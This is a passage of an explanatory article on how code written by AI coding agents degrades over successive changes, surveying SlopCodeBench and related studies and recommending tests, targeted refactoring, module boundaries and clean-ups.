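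The specifications describe only how the program behaves from the outside, so the agent has to choose the internal design and live with it. It starts every checkpoint in a new session, with its files from the previous one but none of the conversation. It never sees the tests. The researchers report three pass rates:

- The strict rate counts checkpoints where the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
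- The isolated rate counts checkpoints where it passes every new test, whatever happens to the old ones.
- The core rate requires only the behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.

The table combines results from the paper, which covers 15 models, with newer results from the benchmark's leaderboard (Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*) as of November 2026. Erosion and verbosity run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

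| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
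| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

In the paper, no model passed all the checkpoints of even one problem. The best strict rate has since risen only from 14.8% to 16.3% (29 checkpoints to 32), while models improved greatly at other programming tasks.

The strict rate is low partly because one early mistake causes the agent to fail every later checkpoint unless it repairs the mistake. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing all the new tests at each checkpoint and never repaired anything, it would strictly pass the fifth checkpoint only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The isolated rate avoids this problem but is still below a third for every model. Agents usually implement what the specification plainly says and miss edge cases that it only implies.

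Checkpoints at the end of a problem also cost 2.2 times as much as those at the start, while the share of the code that the agent changed fell from 97% to 30%. Some of the extra cost is unavoidable because the agent has more code to read. Later checkpoints may also be inherently harder. The benchmark never has an agent start a late checkpoint from clean code, so it can't measure how much of the decline comes from the agent's earlier decisions.

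### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. The calculation starts with cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √lines

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

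In the paper's clearest example, Opus 4.7 worked on a problem called forge. At the first checkpoint, the program's `main()` function had a complexity of 13 and 38 lines, so its mass was 13 × √38, or about 80. By the eighth, it had a complexity of 92 and 240 lines, for a mass of about 1,425. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop. For each of seven options, the loop had two nearly identical branches with no shared helper, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`.

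To turn these masses into erosion scores, suppose the first version also had 10 small helper functions, each with a complexity of 3 and nine lines, for a mass of 9 each. Its erosion score would be 80 / (80 + 90), or 0.47. If the last version had 30 such helpers, its score would be 1,425 / (1,425 + 270), or 0.84. The score nearly doubles even though the agent added 20 tidy functions, because most of the new logic went into a function that already existed.

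The cutoff at 10 makes the score easy to manipulate. If someone split the final `main()` into 12 functions of 20 lines, each with a complexity of about 9, erosion would drop to zero, even if the same pairs of branches were now spread across all 12.

The verbosity score would still reflect some of that. It is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a rule for wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list that the program could filter. The paper used 137 rules, but the leaderboard lists 341 patterns, so the newest models' verbosity scores may not be strictly comparable with the older ones.

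Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and measured up to 30 versions from each project's history.

| Measure | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
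| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The averages are good evidence that the agents' code was more tangled than the human code. The rates of change are harder to compare, because an agent's step adds a set of new features, while a project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be a week or a year. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human projects with enough history, compared with 75.5% for the agents. GPT 6 Astra's verbosity at its highest effort setting, 0.16, is slightly below the human average, but its erosion is not.

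The erosion score also barely predicts whether the next change will work. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the number of lines. No person reviewed or maintained any of the programs, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much erosion slows down human readers.

### What better instructions change

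The prompt in the main experiment contained little beyond an instruction to implement the specification. Another prompt, called "anti-slop", warned agents against very large functions, long chains of conditions, needless checks and variables used only once.

| Model | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | $0.66 → $0.73 |
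| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The code was much cleaner from the first checkpoint, but in most cases it kept getting worse at about the same rate, an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4 with this prompt, which finished with better code than it started with. A cleaner start still helps, because at the average rate a program that begins 20 points lower takes about 15 checkpoints to reach the level where the other started.

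The prompt may explain part of the continued decline. After the first checkpoint, it told agents to focus only on the new features, which discourages restructuring old code. Another prompt had agents plan, write a simple solution, and then refactor it. That lowered GPT 5.5's erosion to 0.29, but its strict rate fell to 8.2%, possibly because refactoring without the old tests broke code that had worked. Neither prompt gave agents a separate session to clean up the code.

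The leaderboard suggests that more effort has a similar effect to better instructions. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at extra high, and GPT 6 Astra's fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The cost roughly quadrupled for Opus and tripled for Astra, while the strict rates changed by less than two points.

### Building on real projects

Programs that an agent writes from scratch differ from a codebase like the billing service, which people designed and still edit. Several benchmarks therefore start from real projects and ask agents to reproduce changes their developers made.

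The simplest study design has an agent make one large change. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a project and had them make all the changes at once, across an average of 21 files. The best model completed 25% of the 48 tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 22.9%, compared with 72.8% on a standard set of single bug reports. These results show that large changes are hard, but because every task starts from the developers' code and ends after one attempt, they can't show whether an agent's own code becomes harder to change over time.

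Decay can be observed only if the agent's changes stay in place for the next task. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has one agent write requirements and another implement them, for up to 20 rounds, until the program matches a version that the developers reached an average of 233 days later. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed, and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half. The programming agent wasn't allowed to run the tests, so results should be better in a normal harness. Most models beat the developers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

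Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, ran the same 98 tasks in two ways. Models scored above 80% when each task began from the developers' code, but the best score was 38% when the agent had to continue from its own code. Agents added new features at a nearly steady pace throughout, but their scores stayed low because they broke existing features faster than they repaired them.

The cause could still be that the agents' code was badly structured or that it was broken. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The study used 100 series of three related changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent did every later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. The experiment covered five coding systems and two models. An agent succeeded if it solved the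 new task and all tests from earlier tasks passed.

| State of the agent's own code before the task | Pairs of runs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents did as well starting from their own earlier code as from the developers' code, as long as the earlier code worked. If it was faulty, they almost never repaired it, and they solved the new task less often. In one project, an agent wrote a function to read text as if it were a file, but the function lost the line breaks. When later asked to make another part of the program accept text, the agent found its faulty function and copied the method.

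This is the strongest evidence against the idea that untidy agent code is the main problem, at least for other agents. But three changes are few, and the typical one was only 17 lines long, while erosion on SlopCodeBench built up over more and larger steps. Pan and colleagues also describe code that passed its tests but still caused trouble. A developer had made a whole module compatible with a new version of Python by defining two names at the top. The agent fixed only the lines the task required. Two tasks later, after the project had gained code that relied on those names, eight of ten tests failed.

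*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often had more trouble working on agent-written code than on the developers' code, even when both passed the same tests. The researchers removed the contents of selected functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. The agent then attempted a further task on both its own version and the developers'. Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points.

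In the code, the difference was most clearly linked to changes in how a function checked its input or handled errors, such as returning nothing where the original raised an error. Existing tests often miss such changes, and the next feature may depend on the old behaviour. Complexity and length didn't explain the difference.

The two studies' results agree more than they appear to. For bug fixes, the most common kind of task, Patel and colleagues found an average drop of about 4 points with models from 2025 and early 2026. Where earlier tests passed, Pan and colleagues estimated a drop of 1.4 points on the new task alone, with a margin of error that reaches 4. Both results are therefore compatible with a small disadvantage, and both suggest that changed behaviour is a larger problem than complicated code.

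### Projects that adopted AI tools

Benchmarks leave out the people who review, correct and redirect agents. Studies of real repositories include them, but researchers can't randomly assign projects to use AI.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed to cancel out trends that affect both. In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. That gain had disappeared after two months, but warnings from automatic code checks stayed 30% higher and complexity 41% higher. The researchers' models also linked the increases in warnings and complexity to slower development later.

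A larger program naturally contains more warnings and complexity, but He and colleagues still found a rise in complexity after allowing for the pace of development. However, projects may adopt Cursor just as they begin an ambitious and complicated phase, which could explain the rise. Most of the projects studied adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results reflect much weaker models than today's.

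*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar method to study agents that submit their own pull requests. It found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, even in projects where the speedup didn't last.

Not every measure got worse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five agents with similar ones from people. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people's changes, and the agents' code was less likely to contain patterns associated with security problems. A low revert rate shows that few changes caused enough trouble for someone to remove them, but it doesn't measure how easy the code will be to extend years later.

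The way a team works may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after projects began using agents, complexity rose by 52.7% in those with the least developed AI instructions and configuration, and by 26.7% in the rest. Teams that write careful instructions probably take more care in other ways too, so the instructions and configuration may not be the cause of the difference. In the projects with the most elaborate set-ups, where agents do the most work, the share of duplicated lines rose by 31.4%.

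### Refactoring, boundaries, clean-up and rewriting

None of these studies tested regular clean-ups, rewrites or enforced module boundaries. The case for each rests on how code decays, with some indirect support from the experiments.

The evidence best supports keeping the tests from earlier requests and having the agent run all of them after every change. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the agents couldn't see those tests, and most of the harm came from failures they didn't detect. Tidying the code addresses a smaller problem, and a team needs the tests before it can refactor safely.

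Refactoring just before a feature puts the effort where the next change will land. Before the billing team adds Austria, the agent could replace the branches in the late-fee function with a table of rules:

```python
RULES = {
    "DE": Rule(grace_days=5, rate=LATE_FEE_RATE),
    "FR": Rule(grace_days=10, rate=0.005),
}
DEFAULT = Rule(grace_days=0, rate=LATE_FEE_RATE)

def late_fee(invoice):
    rule = RULES.get(invoice.country, DEFAULT)
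    if invoice.days_overdue <= rule.grace_days:
        return 0
    return round(invoice.subtotal * rule.rate, 2)
```

The agent commits this step separately. The step must not change any fees, which the agent can confirm by running the tests of earlier behaviour. The agent then adds Austria in a second commit, which needs one new line.

Some evidence supports choosing the place this way. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier changes were more likely to help with the next task when they touched the functions that task needed, and that such tasks took about 14% fewer tokens. The result is exploratory and based on a few dozen cases. A team also has to guess which functions it will need next, though the next request on the list is usually a good guide.

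Enforced module boundaries help stop duplicated code from spreading. The billing team could decide that only the late-fee module may calculate late fees, and that reminders and refunds must call it. A short program can check the imports between modules and reject a commit that breaks the rule. The check will miss a formula that the agent types into the refund code without importing anything, so the team also needs a tool that finds duplicated blocks.

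A scheduled clean-up covers code that nobody is about to change. Once a week, a new session could list the longest functions and the largest duplicated blocks, then propose one small pull request for each. Refactoring carries the same risks as any other edit, though. In Patel and colleagues' tests, refactoring tasks showed the largest average drop when agents worked on agent-written code, about 8 points. If a duplicated block works and rarely changes, it may be better to leave it alone.

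Rewriting from the specification is the most drastic option. It removes the old structure completely, along with every decision that the specification leaves out. The new code may also fail to do what the specification describes. On SlopCodeBench, even the best model, working from a written specification, passed all the hidden tests for new behaviour in only about a third of checkpoints. A rewrite is more reasonable for one module with a clear purpose and good tests. The team can run the old and new late-fee modules side by side on a year of invoices and investigate every difference, since some will be faults in the new code and others will come from rules that nobody wrote down.

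The team can decide when this work is worth the time by comparing how many files similar requests change over the months, instead of relying on a complexity score. If adding Germany meant changing two files and adding Austria means changing nine, the late-fee code needs work before the team adds another country.
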